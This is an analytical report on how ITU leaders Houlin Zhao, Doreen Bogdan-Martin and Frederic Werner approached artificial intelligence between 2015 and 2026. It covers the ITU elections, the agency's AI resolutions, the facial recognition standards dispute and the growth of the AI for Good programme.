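# ITU leaders on artificial intelligence: Houlin Zhao, Doreen Bogdan-Martin and Frederic Werner, 2015–2026

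## The ITU, its Secretary-General and the elections of 2022 and 2026

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the United Nations agency for digital technologies. Governments founded it in 1865 to link their telegraph lines across borders, and it became part of the UN system in 1947. It now has 194 member states and about 1,000 companies, universities and other non-state members. Since 2017 it has run AI for Good, a summit that grew into a year-round programme on the uses of artificial intelligence (AI). As a result, its leaders often speak about AI. Houlin Zhao of China headed the agency from 2015 to 2022, and Doreen Bogdan-Martin of the United States has headed it since January 2023. Frederic Werner, a member of its staff, helped build AI for Good. Their power to act on AI depends on how the ITU works and on what its members have told it to do.

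### What the ITU does and who runs it

Radio signals cross borders, so neighbouring countries that put different services on the same frequency disrupt each other's signals. Satellites in nearby orbits can also interfere with each other. Governments therefore agree through the ITU what each frequency is used for and how to share out orbital slots, and these rules have the force of a treaty. The agency also brings together the engineers and officials who write technical standards, so that equipment made in one country works in another. An ITU standard (formally a "Recommendation") is voluntary unless a country writes it into law. The rest of the agency's work is helping countries with weak networks, mostly by providing training, advising regulators and looking for investors. A reorganisation in 1992 gave radio, standards and development a sector each (Staviskaya, 2022, *Russia and ITU*).

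The Plenipotentiary Conference, a meeting of all the member states every four years, has final authority over the ITU. The members set general policy, adopt the strategic and financial plans and elect the leadership, with one vote per country. A Council of 48 member states governs between conferences. In *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling* (2026), Fiona Alexander, a former US official, ranks the Council and the 12-member Radio Regulations Board as the ITU's two most powerful governing bodies. She explains that the Council controls the money, and the Board interprets binding treaty law and settles disputes over airwaves and space.

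The members also elect five full-time executives: the Secretary-General, a deputy, and the directors of the Radiocommunication, Standardization and Development Bureaus. According to ITU News Magazine's *Plenipotentiary Conference 2022* (2022), the Secretary-General is responsible for overall management and is the ITU's legal representative, while the directors organise the work of the three sectors. The Secretary-General therefore works with four people she did not choose, elected by the same members. Chaesub Lee, a candidate for deputy in 2022, called this a "federal structure". Tomas Lamanauskas, who beat him, wrote that managing the ITU "is a team sport".

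Werner is an appointed official who works under the five elected leaders, and member states have never voted on him or on his views about AI.

### What the members have asked for on AI

In 2022, five years after AI for Good began, the Plenipotentiary Conference in Bucharest adopted Resolution 214, *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/information and communication technologies*. *Key takeaways from the 2022 ITU Plenipotentiary*, a civil-society review of the meeting by Global Partners Digital, identifies it as the ITU's first AI-specific resolution.

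The members resolved that the ITU should continue its work on AI as it relates to telecommunications, and that it should "foster a telecommunication/ICT ecosystem for deployment of AI technologies" (ICT stands for information and communication technology). In other words, the ITU should help use AI to run networks better and help build networks that can support AI. It must do both "within its mandate and core competencies".

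The Secretary-General received six instructions. She must coordinate the work, keep it focused on those two aims, and continue cooperating with other UN agencies on AI for sustainable development, for instance through AI for Good. She must also share information and advice, particularly with developing countries, look for chances to work with other organisations, and report on all of this to the Council every year and to the next Plenipotentiary Conference.

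Resolution 214 does not contain the words "risk", "safety", "ethics" or "governance". The closest it comes is mentioning, twice, the "opportunities and challenges" of AI in telecommunications. It also notes that other bodies, including UNESCO and the OECD, were already developing principles and standards for AI. The resolution treats AI as a matter of network engineering and, to a lesser extent, development aid.

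Later resolutions gave the ITU further formal support for its work on AI. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI, 78/265 and 78/311. In a submission to the UN's commission on science and technology, ITU (2025) described its AI programme as guided by Resolution 214 and "amplified" by these two, which it summarised as support for secure and trustworthy AI and for cooperation on capacity building. The assembly that directs the ITU's standards work also met in New Delhi in 2024 and agreed eight new resolutions, according to ITU's *New global agreements on AI, metaverse and sustainability* (2024). The assembly's Resolution 101 concerns AI standards. (The Plenipotentiary Conference has a different Resolution 101, discussed below, which concerns Internet Protocol networks and not AI.) A development conference in Baku added Resolution 91 in 2025.

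AI governance became part of the ITU's work through the UN General Assembly, whose resolution 79/325 set up a scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of UN member states. The ITU shares the secretariat of both with UNESCO and the UN's technology envoy, so it helps run the talks but has no authority over what states agree there.

The clearest account of how the office uses these mandates is ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026), the annual report that Bogdan-Martin sent to the Council that March. In 2025 she had started a review of everything the ITU did on AI. Her staff found more than 100 activities and judged whether to expand, keep or end them. The ITU and UNESCO support a working group on AI that spans more than 60 UN bodies. The ITU also compiles the UN's catalogue of AI projects, which grew from 406 entries in 2024 to 729 in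 2025. The ITU and its members had published or were developing over 470 AI standards and related publications. Bogdan-Martin asked the Council only to "note the document", though she mentioned a separate request for more money.

A Secretary-General can convene governments and companies, speak in public, report, propose a budget and coordinate other UN agencies, but cannot license or inspect AI systems, restrict their use, or bind a state to anything. The ITU has a treaty for radio and a board to interpret it, but only voluntary standards and meetings for AI.

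### Bucharest, 2022

Two candidates stood to succeed Zhao, whose second term was ending. Bogdan-Martin had begun her career in 1989 at the US Department of Commerce and had spent most of it at the ITU, most recently as director of the Development Bureau. Her rival, Rashid Ismailov, was a former Russian deputy minister of communications who had chaired the ITU Council in 2018. Capacity Media's *US versus Russia in competition for next ITU head* reports that he had also been president of the mobile operator VimpelCom and had worked for Ericsson, Nokia and Huawei.

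The vote on 29 September 2022 took one round. ITU (2022) recorded 139 votes for Bogdan-Martin and 25 for Ismailov, with 172 member states present and voting and a required majority of 83. Eight delegations therefore backed neither candidate. Industry officials had expected her to win, but by a smaller margin, according to Communications Daily's *American Bogdan-Martin Elected as First Woman to Lead ITU* (2022). She was also the first American in the post since 1965.

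Many observers saw the race as a fight over who controls the internet. Private companies, engineers, civil society and governments run the internet's shared systems together, an arrangement that its supporters call the multistakeholder model. Its best-known institution is ICANN, the non-profit corporation that coordinates domain names. According to Alexander, the United States and its allies wanted to keep this model, Russia and China wanted top-down control by governments, and the two sides were fighting over this at the ITU. Alexander is hardly neutral, having managed the transfer of ICANN's oversight from the US government to the wider internet community, but others saw the race in similar terms. The Casimir Pulaski Foundation, a Polish think tank, accused the ITU under Zhao of undermining the multistakeholder system and seeking a mandate over internet standards. On the day of the vote,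 CircleID's *ITU Secretary-General Elect Doreen Bogdan-Martin* (2022) described Ismailov's agenda as "divisive" and "techno-political".

Russia's invasion of Ukraine intensified all this. Ismailov could not travel, so he addressed the Geneva press by video link. The Geneva Observer's *ITU elections* reported that he said his bank account was frozen and that he supported his country "right or wrong".

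Ismailov's own texts only partly support the internet-control reading. His programme, which the ITU circulated a year before the vote as *Candidacy for the post of Secretary-General* (2021), was headed "Five Steps to the ICTs Humanization". He proposed broadband for all, more attention to developing countries, open standards, and a limit of two terms for elected officials. He did not propose that states or the ITU take over domain names or internet addresses, and he complained that states, as well as corporations and regulators, were pulling the "digital blanket" towards themselves. He also wanted closer cooperation with bodies including the Internet Engineering Task Force, the open community of engineers that writes the internet's core protocols, which is not an obvious step for a candidate intent on replacing the multistakeholder model.

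His 2022 interview with ITU News Magazine has a sharper tone. He wrote that the ITU should not be "a bureaucracy inscribed in a unipolar world" and that most of its members lacked the "digital sovereignty" to play an independent role. He called the ITU their last hope of inclusion, because each country there has one vote. He also likened digital regulation to the codes for aviation and outer space, fields in which governments make the rules by treaty. This is an argument for more rule-making between governments, well beyond what the ITU does today, but it falls short of a plan for state control of the internet. A reader could infer such a plan only by also considering the policy of the government that nominated him. That inference may be reasonable for a former deputy minister who backed his country right or wrong, but his programme alone would not support it.

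Russians also had a grievance about the ITU's leadership. Staviskaya observes that no Russian has led the organisation in more than 150 years, and Ismailov calculated that all its elected officials had come from just 24 countries.

Bogdan-Martin hardly touched the dispute. She promised in the same magazine to lead "without political agenda". Her vision statement, also published as ITU's *Candidacy for the post of Secretary-General* (2021), put universal connectivity first, followed by partnerships and better management. She wrote about competition, investment and a voice for civil society, but made no argument about who should run the internet.

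The ITU's members, not its Secretary-General, decide what it may do about the internet. The conference that elected Bogdan-Martin by a landslide went on for another two weeks, but the support for her did not extend to all the proposed changes to its resolutions. Global Partners Digital reports that attempts to add language on closer coordination with multistakeholder bodies failed, as did some mild new language on gender. USCIB, a US business association that had supported Bogdan-Martin, was content that American negotiators had held off the more ambitious changes to the Plenipotentiary's Resolution 101, on Internet Protocol networks. A victory for Ismailov would have given Russia a platform and some influence over the secretariat, but not the votes to rewrite those resolutions.

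The two programmes differed on AI, though the commentary on the internet tended to obscure this. Bogdan-Martin named AI after 5G, 6G and the Internet of Things in a list of technologies that the ITU should be "at the vanguard of understanding", and made a general promise to guard against the harmful effects of digital innovation. Only Ismailov, who lost the election, called for "unified international rules" for drones and for autonomous physical and virtual systems with elements of AI. He wanted these rules as both technical regulations and ethical codes, along with recommendations for updating national laws. He did not specify who would write or enforce the rules, and the members adopted nothing of the kind in Resolution 214 two weeks after the election.

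### Doha, 2026

Bogdan-Martin ran unopposed in 2026. On 12 November, at the Plenipotentiary Conference in Doha, she received 164 of 173 votes, according to Gulf Times' *ITU Secretary-General reelected for second term* (2026). Her second four-year term begins in January 2027. Because she was the only candidate, the total is weak evidence of support for any particular policy, including on AI. Zhao's predecessor, Hamadoun Touré of Mali, also ran unopposed for his second term and received 151 votes from 157 countries, according to ITU (2010).

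The members chose Adel Darwish of Bahrain as Deputy Secretary-General and, as bureau directors, Seizo Onoe of Japan for Standardization, Eric Fournier of France for Radiocommunication and Nele Leosk of Estonia for Development. Alexander welcomed the result because it leaves democracies in control of the ITU's leadership, and judged that the open battles over internet governance seem to be fading. She also noted that no African holds any of the five posts, since Leosk unseated Cosmas Zavazava of Zimbabwe.

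AI takes up more space in Bogdan-Martin's second programme than in her first. In ITU's *Candidacy for the post of Secretary-General* (2025), she listed AI for Good first among her achievements in new technology. For the next term she promised to "lead global dialogues on AI and frontier technologies", to widen access to computing power and digital skills, and to use AI tools inside the ITU. She proposed no rules for AI and asked for no new powers over it. In the diplomatic note presenting her candidacy, the US government praised her work on connectivity, standards, oversight and partnerships with business, but did not mention AI.

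## Houlin Zhao on AI, 2015–2022

Zhao directed the ITU's Standardization Bureau from 1999 to 2006 and was Deputy Secretary-General from 2007 to 2014, according to the World Economic Forum's *Zhao Houlin*. Member states elected him Secretary-General in Busan, South Korea, in 2014. They re-elected him unopposed in Dubai on 1 November 2018, according to *ITU PP-18*, ICANN's day-by-day account of that year's conference.

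Zhao took an industry-friendly position on AI. He wanted the ITU to help companies develop the technology and spread its benefits, and in 2018 he told member states that it was too early to regulate. Over the same period, he named more and more of AI's risks.

### The opening speech of June 2017

Zhao opened the first AI for Good summit in Geneva on 7 June 2017. ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit* (2017), a live caption of the session, garbles some names and omits some words, but the argument is clear enough.

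He began with the board game Go. The year before, an AI program (Google DeepMind's AlphaGo) had beaten the South Korean champion Lee Sedol, and now the world's top player had lost too. The caption reads "ten years ago" for this second defeat, almost certainly a mishearing of "ten days ago".

From the matches, Zhao turned to a lunch he had had with the chairman of Nokia in Helsinki the day before. They had set no agenda, but the chairman brought up AI and they talked about it for more than an hour and a half. In Zhao's retelling, the chairman said that in 2016 the machine had still played like a very intelligent human whom people had a chance of beating, but that in 2017 the best players could not win a single match and the machine looked like God. The chairman wondered whether machines would soon treat patients better than doctors do, and whether a machine could serve as a judge. He also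 complained that technology was advancing exponentially while society and governments had failed to keep up.

Those were all the chairman's opinions. Zhao told the chairman that UN Secretary-General António Guterres had phoned him in early February, talked for about 40 minutes and asked the ITU to brief him on AI. Zhao concluded that Guterres and the chairman thought alike, and that the UN was therefore "a good friend of industry".

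The chairman had said that governments were too slow, and Guterres had asked for information. Zhao took the two conversations as grounds for a partnership, and said that UN agencies should work with companies and academics to promote AI innovation and "create a good environment" for its development. This is an odd conclusion, since a listener could as easily have concluded that governments needed to hurry up.

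He then told the audience what he called a secret. Guterres had intended to set up a special advisory committee on AI, and Zhao was supposed to start work on it at the end of March, but Guterres then suggested waiting until after the summit. Zhao took this to mean that Guterres was counting on the participants for advice about how the UN could work with industry. This story relies on Zhao's account. Guterres's own message to the summit, *The Secretary-General's video message to the Artificial Intelligence for Global Good Summit* (2017), does not mention a committee, though it offers the UN as a "universal platform for discussion".

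Near the end, Zhao gave his own opinion that human intelligence was still more powerful than AI, "at least at this moment", because people have imagination. He said industry leaders seemed to agree. AI at the time learned from data that people gave it, and he thought its imagination was still weaker than people's. He offered no evidence for this beyond his conversations, and he limited the claim to the systems of 2017.

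In the caption, Zhao speaks of "challenges" but names no specific risk of AI as his own concern. Guterres, whose video had played minutes earlier, listed cybersecurity, human rights, privacy and jobs, and warned that developing countries faced the highest risk of being left behind. Zhao came a little closer to such a warning in the foreword to ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit Report* (2017). He and the head of the XPRIZE Foundation, a non-profit that runs prize competitions and co-organised the summit, wrote that AI would improve life for everyone only if government, industry and civil society also worked together to "manage related risks".

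### Messages and speeches in 2018

Zhao began to name AI's risks in an editorial for ITU News Magazine's *Artificial intelligence for global good* (2018). He listed problems of trust (including security), worsening inequality and disruption of employment. He added that addressing them might be as difficult as delivering AI's benefits, a stronger warning than anything in his 2017 speech.

He was vaguer in *Message from ITU Secretary-General* (2018), issued for World Telecommunication and Information Society Day, which the ITU marks every 17 May. That year's theme was "Enabling the positive use of Artificial Intelligence for All". Zhao wrote that people were developing AI at unprecedented speed, that it would greatly change the economy and society, and that it brought "many opportunities and challenges", but he did not say what the challenges were. He wrote that the ITU wished to work with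 researchers, companies, governments and other UN agencies to "facilitate the AI development" and bring its benefits to all.

Zhao opened the second AI for Good summit that week, on 15 May. He said that big data was driving AI out of the laboratory and into everyday life, with "serious implications for privacy and security". *Artificial Intelligence For Good* (Saez, 2018) also reported the uses Zhao had in mind: raising crop yields, managing natural disasters and diagnosing illness. He also hoped that AI would help the ITU extend broadband to the people who most needed it.

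In his closing speech two days later, he called AI for Good an "unstoppable" movement but admitted that few of the more than 800 participants came from Africa, according to the live caption (ITU, *AI for Good Global Summit*, 2018). He had promoted the summit at a meeting in Africa only a week earlier, too late for experts there to arrange the trip. He insisted that young African engineers were already doing plenty of work on AI, and said that the ITU had to try much harder to reach them. He also said that good AI depends on good data.

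In these texts, Zhao mainly asked companies to take part, share expertise and contribute money. His signed invitation to the 2018 summit described it to potential sponsors, including countries, as an excellent chance to position themselves as "an AI leader on the global policy stage". He asked governments to think about how AI would affect them and to join the discussion, but did not ask them to pass laws.

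### The AI resolution that failed in Dubai

That November, at the Plenipotentiary Conference in Dubai, the member states had to decide how much the ITU should do on AI. Several regional groups had proposed resolutions on AI and big data. The conference works by consensus except in elections, and delegates put square brackets around any wording they have not agreed on. When the AI text reached the plenary on 15 November, the whole document was in brackets.

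The main dispute was over a clause on what the ITU would not do. RIPE Labs' *ITU Plenipotentiary 2018* (2018), an account by observers from the body that allocates internet addresses in Europe, quotes the wording as excluding "regulatory guidance or governance for AI technologies". The United States, Canada, Japan, New Zealand and the European group wanted the resolution to set limits on the ITU's AI work. The African group, Russia, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates wanted the clause deleted because they thought a resolution should not narrow the mandate in the ITU's constitution. Russia's delegate said developed countries should not dictate to developing ones what the organisation would do.

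Both sides had practical reasons. Dickinson's *Recap of the 2018 ITU Plenipotentiary* (2018) explains that private companies in rich countries make most digital services, and many developing countries could not judge whether these were useful or harmful. They trusted the ITU to advise them and did not trust the rich countries. Developed countries feared that the ITU would duplicate the work of other bodies and move into fields where it lacked expertise. Civil society groups also objected that the ITU is a closed forum where only governments speak and vote at the top level. For this reason, Global Partners Digital's *ITU Plenipotentiary Conference 2018* (2018) counted the defeat of the AI and big data resolutions as a success.

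ITU's *Minutes of the seventeenth plenary meeting* (2018) record that Zhao spoke first to calm the fear of regulation. He said the ITU had held its two AI summits because industry had asked for and sponsored them, and that no member state had requested them. He had told Guterres that AI was at an early stage and that it was "still quite early to consider regulatory issues". Zhao said industry saw the ITU as an ally, and that the ITU should keep that trust and not hurry to write regulations.

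Later in the session he went further and said that regulatory work would begin only at the request of industry. This is his most striking recorded statement on AI governance, because the head of an intergovernmental organisation was telling governments that companies would decide when rule-making should start. He may have meant it mainly as reassurance, since he needed to win over the delegates who feared regulation, but it fits what he had said about industry since 2017.

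He then proposed, as a compromise, that the conference drop the disputed section and instruct the ITU Council to study where the organisation could contribute on AI within its mandate. South Africa, Jordan, Tanzania, Ghana and Egypt were willing to accept this. The United States objected that all ITU members should settle the organisation's role, not the Council, which includes only some of them. Canada called the idea premature, and Romania, speaking for the European group, preferred no resolution to one without consensus.

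In 2018, Zhao and the Americans agreed that the ITU should not regulate AI, but they differed over whether to put that in writing. His assurances could not bind a later Secretary-General, let alone the members, so a delegation worried about the long term had good reason to insist on a written limit. But the ITU's legal adviser warned that the broad wording of the proposed limit could in practice stop the organisation from doing some of its core work, particularly on technical standards.

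The chairman closed the debate without a resolution, and Zhao asked the members to accept this. The session ended at 5:25 a.m. The defeat had little effect on the ITU's existing work. ICANN reported that while the European and American groups were arguing that any mandate to set AI standards was premature, the secretariat confirmed that several ITU study groups were already working on such standards. Four years later, the European group, CEPT, submitted its own draft, *Artificial Intelligence technologies in support of telecommunications/ICTs* (2022), to the conference that adopted Resolution 214.

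### From autonomous weapons to the pandemic

Zhao gave his longest list of risks when he opened the third summit on 28 May 2019. He said AI raised questions of privacy and trust, and brought risks of job losses, biased algorithms, autonomous weapons and "social manipulation". According to UN News' *Artificial intelligence summit focuses on fighting hunger, climate crisis*, he told the audience that no nation, organisation, company or community could meet these challenges alone, and called for "unprecedented collaboration" between government, industry, academia and civil society.

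Guterres's message to the same summit also called for cooperation, which he wanted to lead to norms, self-regulation and, when needed, legally binding instruments. He gave lethal autonomous weapons as a case where binding instruments were needed. Zhao had named the same weapons as a problem but had not proposed a rule for them.

He was more concrete about access, saying in a statement from ITU (2019) that AI would have its greatest impact when everyone could benefit from it, and that AI and data "need to be a shared resource". ITU's *AI for Good* (2019), a post published the same month about a meeting of G7 digital ministers, describes the marginalisation of countries with weak technology as a significant risk and building up their capacity as everyone's responsibility. Its unnamed author asks the G7 countries to stay active in the ITU's work on AI.

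During the COVID-19 pandemic, Zhao shifted his emphasis back to AI's uses. In his editorial for ITU News Magazine's *AI for Good* (2020), he wrote that AI had "enormous potential" to speed up progress on all 17 Sustainable Development Goals. Travel restrictions had forced the summit online, and he presented the year-round programme that replaced it as a way to reach more people. In *How we can build a stronger digital economy, together*, based on his remarks to G20 ministers that year, he thanked Saudi Arabia for highlighting AI and welcomed the attention to affordable connectivity and small businesses. In its COVID-19 messaging, ITU committed itself and the World Health Organization to using AI and big data to diagnose, contain and predict outbreaks.

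### The facial recognition dispute

On 1 December 2019 the Financial Times reported in *Chinese tech groups shaping UN facial recognition standards*, citing leaked documents, that ZTE, Dahua, China Telecom and other Chinese companies were proposing ITU standards for facial recognition, video monitoring and the surveillance of cities and vehicles. Experts told the newspaper that developing countries in Africa, the Middle East and Asia commonly adopt the ITU's voluntary standards as policy. Richard Wingfield of Global Partners Digital said that African states tend to accept the standards because they lack the resources to write their own.

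The draft's contents caused as much concern as its authors. Biometric Update reported in *Standards for biometric surveillance being drafted for ITU by Chinese businesses* that the draft required systems to store race, skin colour, birthmarks and scars in a database. Mehwish Ansari of Article 19, a human rights group, said that the ITU's standards meetings had virtually no experts on human rights, consumer protection or data protection. The ITU had already approved a ZTE and China Mobile proposal in June 2019 for a smart street light standard that included an option for AI video monitoring. A source working closely with the ITU told the Financial Times that one of ZTE's products closely matched the proposal.

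Bilel Jamoussi, the official in charge of the ITU's study groups, replied for the organization. Potoroaca, in *Leaked documents show Chinese tech companies are shaping UN facial recognition standards*, quotes him as saying that the principles of the process aim to ensure "that all voices are heard" and that standards have the consensus of a diverse global membership. That is a fair description of the procedure, but it does not answer Ansari's complaint that the people who would object were not present, or explain why a technical standard should specify the recording of race.

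Axios' *China's move on face-recognition standards* (2019) offered a better defence. Technical standards usually cover matters such as how to encode an MP3 file so that any device can play it, and do not restrict what the file contains. A standards body may therefore be the wrong place to fight over human rights. This argument works for file formats and camera compatibility, but it is much weaker for the leaked draft, because listing the personal features a system must store is already a decision about content.

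Some critics connected the dispute to Zhao's nationality. In October 2020 the Financial Times' *From AI to facial recognition* described him as a former Chinese government official who had repeatedly praised the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme, and defended Huawei against American accusations that its equipment could be used for spying. In *Corporations and the Making of Public Standards in International Law*, the legal scholar Jan Wouters lists Zhao's years in office among the signs of China's growing influence over standards bodies. Zhao's praise for Chinese policy is a reasonable ground for doubting his neutrality, but it is not evidence that he helped advance the facial recognition proposals.

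Zhao had little formal control over the ITU's standards. Member companies bring proposals to the study groups, where experts from industry, government and universities draft the standards. An assembly of the members sets each group's mandate and picks its leaders. Wouters notes that China sends the largest delegation to these groups, and that Huawei alone has reportedly submitted about 2,000 proposals. Chaesub Lee, as director of the Standardization Bureau, organised the groups' work, and Zhao could not veto a company's proposal. He could have argued in public for bringing human rights experts into the study groups, or asked the members whether a standard should cover race at all. But a year earlier in Dubai he had told the members that the ITU should keep the trust of industry, which was represented in the study groups by the companies proposing the surveillance standards.

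## Frederic Werner and the building of AI for Good, 2016–2026

AI for Good developed within the Standardization Bureau, the office that also organised the study groups in the facial recognition dispute. Frederic Werner is the bureau's head of strategic engagement, and ITU's *About us* describes him as a "co-creator" of the summit. Several other people also have a claim to that title, some with earlier evidence.

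### Who started the summit

ITU and the XPRIZE Foundation founded the AI for Good summit together. XPRIZE had launched a $5 million competition with IBM for teams using AI on social problems. In a 2019 article for ITU, XPRIZE wrote that the two organisations had joined three years earlier to "co-create and launch" the summit. AI Commons, a group that Amir Banifatemi of XPRIZE co-founded, dates the decisive meeting between the two organisations' leaders to early 2016.

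The best evidence about individuals comes from the first summit. At the closing session on 9 June 2017, XPRIZE's chief executive, Marcus Shingles, thanked three people for making the summit happen: Banifatemi, who ran the IBM competition; Reinhard Scholl, deputy director of the Standardization Bureau; and Stephen Ibaraki, a Canadian investor and technology writer. Zhao then thanked Banifatemi and Ibaraki by name and the ITU's staff as a group, according to the live caption in ITU's *Closing Session* (2017). Neither speaker named Werner. ITU's *Steering Committee* lists the same three men.

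The case for Ibaraki as "founder" rests largely on IT World Canada's *The summit of AI for social good*, which appeared that month. Dave O'Leary, who wrote it, was a business associate of Ibaraki's, and Ibaraki himself wrote for the outlet. O'Leary reports that Ibaraki met the ITU in May 2016 and later introduced it to the XPRIZE competition, which is hard to reconcile with a founding meeting in early 2016. He also claims that the summit was "meaningfully impacting 7.2 billion" people, or nearly everyone then alive. Ibaraki was clearly one of the main organisers, but O'Leary's account is weak evidence that he was more than that.

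Scholl has a stronger claim. IVECF's *Mr. Reinhard Scholl*, a conference biography, calls him a co-founder and says he was managing director of AI for Good from 2017 to 2023. His superior, the bureau's director Chaesub Lee, was accountable to the members for the programme. O'Leary credits the leadership of Lee, Zhao and Shingles, but it is unclear how much of the organising Lee did himself.

Werner came to the ITU from communications and marketing jobs in Brussels. The World AI Cannes Festival lists his duties at the bureau as digital marketing, communications, membership, business development, fundraising, community building and event design. This work turns a conference into a programme, and someone who did it from the start could fairly call himself one of the programme's creators. But the biographies that credit him this way were written after the summit and do not specify what he did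 in 2016 and 2017. "Co-creator" is defensible if it means one of a group. The evidence from 2017 does not support "co-founder", the term used in GZERO Media's *How AI for Good is tackling the digital divide* (July 2025).

### From three days in Geneva to a year-round programme

The first summit was small. Zhao said at its close that more than 470 speakers and participants had attended and close to 5,000 people had watched online.

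Two guests used the closing session to lower expectations. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said it was not clear that AI was a large part of the solution to hunger. He also warned that many successful AI applications "evaporate" because nobody sets up an organisation to maintain them. Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research, described a project to treat blindness in Africa. Some patients refused to walk for days to a hospital because they did not believe an operation would cure them. The project gave them a paper certificate promising the operation, which they would have received anyway. Norvig did not want to place AI "above the shovel, the truck" and other useful tools.

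The organisers wanted the second summit, in May 2018, to be "action-oriented", according to ITU's *A global dialogue on AI’s potential for good (Q&A)*, an interview with Lee. Teams at the summit drew up 35 project proposals. One lasting result was a joint group with the World Health Organization (WHO) on AI for health.

The online programme that replaced the summit in 2020 consisted of webinars, competitions and courses. By early 2023 it ran about 150 online events a year and reached over 300,000 people in 183 countries, according to Pizzuto's *Frederic Werner talks AI for Good*, an account of an interview Werner gave in Cannes. Pizzuto adds that the online format brought a better balance of men and women and more people from developing countries. Zhao had complained about this imbalance in 2018. In 2022 the ITU launched the Neural Network, a website where participants find content and each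 other.

The summit returned to Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2023, the first since ChatGPT made generative AI famous. Participants still looked for practical uses of AI, but they also discussed "guardrails and global AI governance frameworks", according to ITU's *Statement on the closing of the 2023 AI for Good Global Summit* (2023). Werner said later that year that no one could have anticipated generative AI and its effect on the world.

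The attendance figures published since then are not comparable. Northeast Herald's *Global AI summit in Geneva fights misinformation and deepfakes*, apparently about the 2024 summit, gives 25,000 people from 145 countries. ITU (2025) reported over 11,000 participants from 169 countries in July 2025, with many more online. ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026) gives over 12,000 from 177 countries for July 2026. The 25,000 may include online viewers, so attendance probably did not halve after 2024. The 2025 and 2026 totals also include a second event held the same week, part of the UN's long-running World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) process.

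Figures for the online community vary too. The ITU's "About us" page, which dates from 2025 or later, lists over 37,000 active contributors in more than 180 countries. Cartwright, in *AI for Good in a fragmented world*, reports more than 55,000 members in 180 countries in early 2026. The difference may not reflect growth, because some members may have only registered without contributing.

The newest large part of the programme is the AI Skills Coalition, a partnership that offers free online courses. By Cartwright's count, it had over 70 partner organisations and nearly 200 courses in 13 languages in early 2026. Three more partners joined during the July 2026 summit week, with the musician will.i.am as the coalition's goodwill ambassador. These figures do not measure how many people finished a course or gained new skills.

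### The health focus group, from idea to test

Werner often cites the focus group on AI for health, which the ITU and WHO started in 2018, as evidence that AI for Good produces results. In *To make AI truly inclusive, don't leave it to the experts*, a December 2023 interview with Huawei's Gavin Allen, he said the problem was that a mayor or hospital director might have to choose among hundreds or thousands of AI health products with no common way to compare them.

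An ITU focus group first looks at which standards already exist, where they overlap and what is missing. It also collects promising uses and works out what each would need. People who are not ITU members can take part, so outside experts such as doctors can contribute. The results then go to the formal study groups, where members can turn them into standards.

The health group worked on conditions including breast cancer, Alzheimer's disease, and eye and skin diseases. Its central idea was a shared benchmark, in which developers would submit their programs and the group would run them on test data the developers had never seen. Otherwise, a program could score well simply because it had learned from the test cases. Werner told Allen that the group had created a system to test algorithms and help buyers make informed decisions. The group's work also contributed to WHO's 2023 guidance on regulating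 AI for health.

The focus group ended that year, and the ITU, WHO and the World Intellectual Property Organization replaced it with a permanent Global Initiative on AI for Health. This gave the work the follow-up organisation that Russell had asked for in 2017, and it is fair evidence that the summits produce results. It is weaker evidence that health care improved, because a focus group cannot adopt a standard, an ITU standard does not bind hospitals, and Werner gave no figures for how many buyers had used the tests or what they had rejected after using them.

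### Werner's views

Werner often says that AI is "too important to leave to the experts", a line he attributes to the experts themselves. He used versions of it in 2023, 2025 and 2026. He wants governments, companies, universities, charities, artists and athletes to discuss AI together, with developing countries fully represented, for practical as well as democratic reasons. For example, a phone app that detects skin cancer has to work on every skin colour and in places with unreliable electricity. He told Allen that fast-moving technology companies tend to leave these requirements for later.

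Werner compared the timing of regulation to that of standards. If you standardise too early, "you stifle innovation", he said, but if you do it too late, there may be harm. Few people would disagree, but he did not say how to recognise the right moment. Zhao had at least given an answer in 2018, which was to wait until industry asks, though it was a bad one. Werner was also optimistic that countries would agree, because nobody wants unethical AI or unsafe autonomous cars. But governments that agree on this may still disagree about who should test a car and who should pay when it crashes.

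In the conversation that Cartwright wrote up, at the India AI Impact Summit in early 2026, Werner said that the British AI Safety Summit had concentrated on existential risk and guardrails, that the meetings in Korea and France had turned to innovation and investment, and that summits in India and Africa were now turning to impact. This describes the summits reasonably well, but it is a doubtful guide to where the debate will end up. According to Pizzuto, Werner had already described a shift in early 2023 from fear of machines taking over to working out what AI is good for, and the British summit, with its focus on existential risk, followed that November. He also spoke of a pendulum between optimism and caution, which fits the record better than a steady movement from safety to impact.

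In GZERO Media's *Empowering local communities using AI* (2026), Werner urges investment in useful applications of AI rather than a focus only on risks, saying "Where you look is where you go." He sees optimism growing in many developing countries and scepticism rising in Europe and North America. He hopes edge AI (small models that run on local devices) will let poorer countries skip some expensive infrastructure, as Kenya did with mobile money. He does not think this will happen by itself, and wants funding for local languages and digital skills.

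Cartwright's article mixes Werner's remarks with its own summary, so his exact position on some questions is unclear. The article states firmly that education systems are unprepared and that everyone must learn to use AI responsibly throughout life. It is more cautious about jobs. People could use AI to invent new products and industries, but new graduates in some sectors are finding fewer openings, and the International Labour Organization has found that automation may hit women's jobs in developing countries disproportionately hard.

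The article also discusses "sovereign AI", meaning a country's ability to control its own data and build its own systems without depending entirely on foreign models. It describes open-source models as attractive to poorer countries because they are cheap and adaptable, but warns that anyone can misuse them. It proposes balancing open collaboration with strong international standards. This proposal is vague about how to prevent misuse, since a standard does little to stop someone who has already downloaded a model and intends to ignore the standard.

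### The 134 targets and the 59

Pizzuto's account of the 2023 interview includes a statistic favourable to the programme. A "recent mapping" had found that AI could help 134 of the 169 targets in the 17 Sustainable Development Goals and hinder 59. The article adds that there are "still more positive use cases" than negative ones.

Ricardo Vinuesa and colleagues published the mapping in *Nature Communications* in 2020. They divided the targets among experts from several disciplines, who looked for published evidence that AI might help or hinder each one and then agreed on the answers by consensus. They did not measure AI's actual effects on outcomes such as hunger or schooling.

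The two numbers add up to 193, but there are only 169 targets, so at least 24 must be on both lists. AI could help or harm those targets, and the count does not show which effect is larger. It also gives every target the same weight, so a small improvement in one can offset serious damage to another. Vinuesa and colleagues warned that researchers and companies have an interest in publishing good news about AI, and that harms may take longer to show up in studies. All their evidence dates from before the generative AI boom. The mapping is useful for deciding where to look for benefits and harms, but it does not show that the benefits will be greater.

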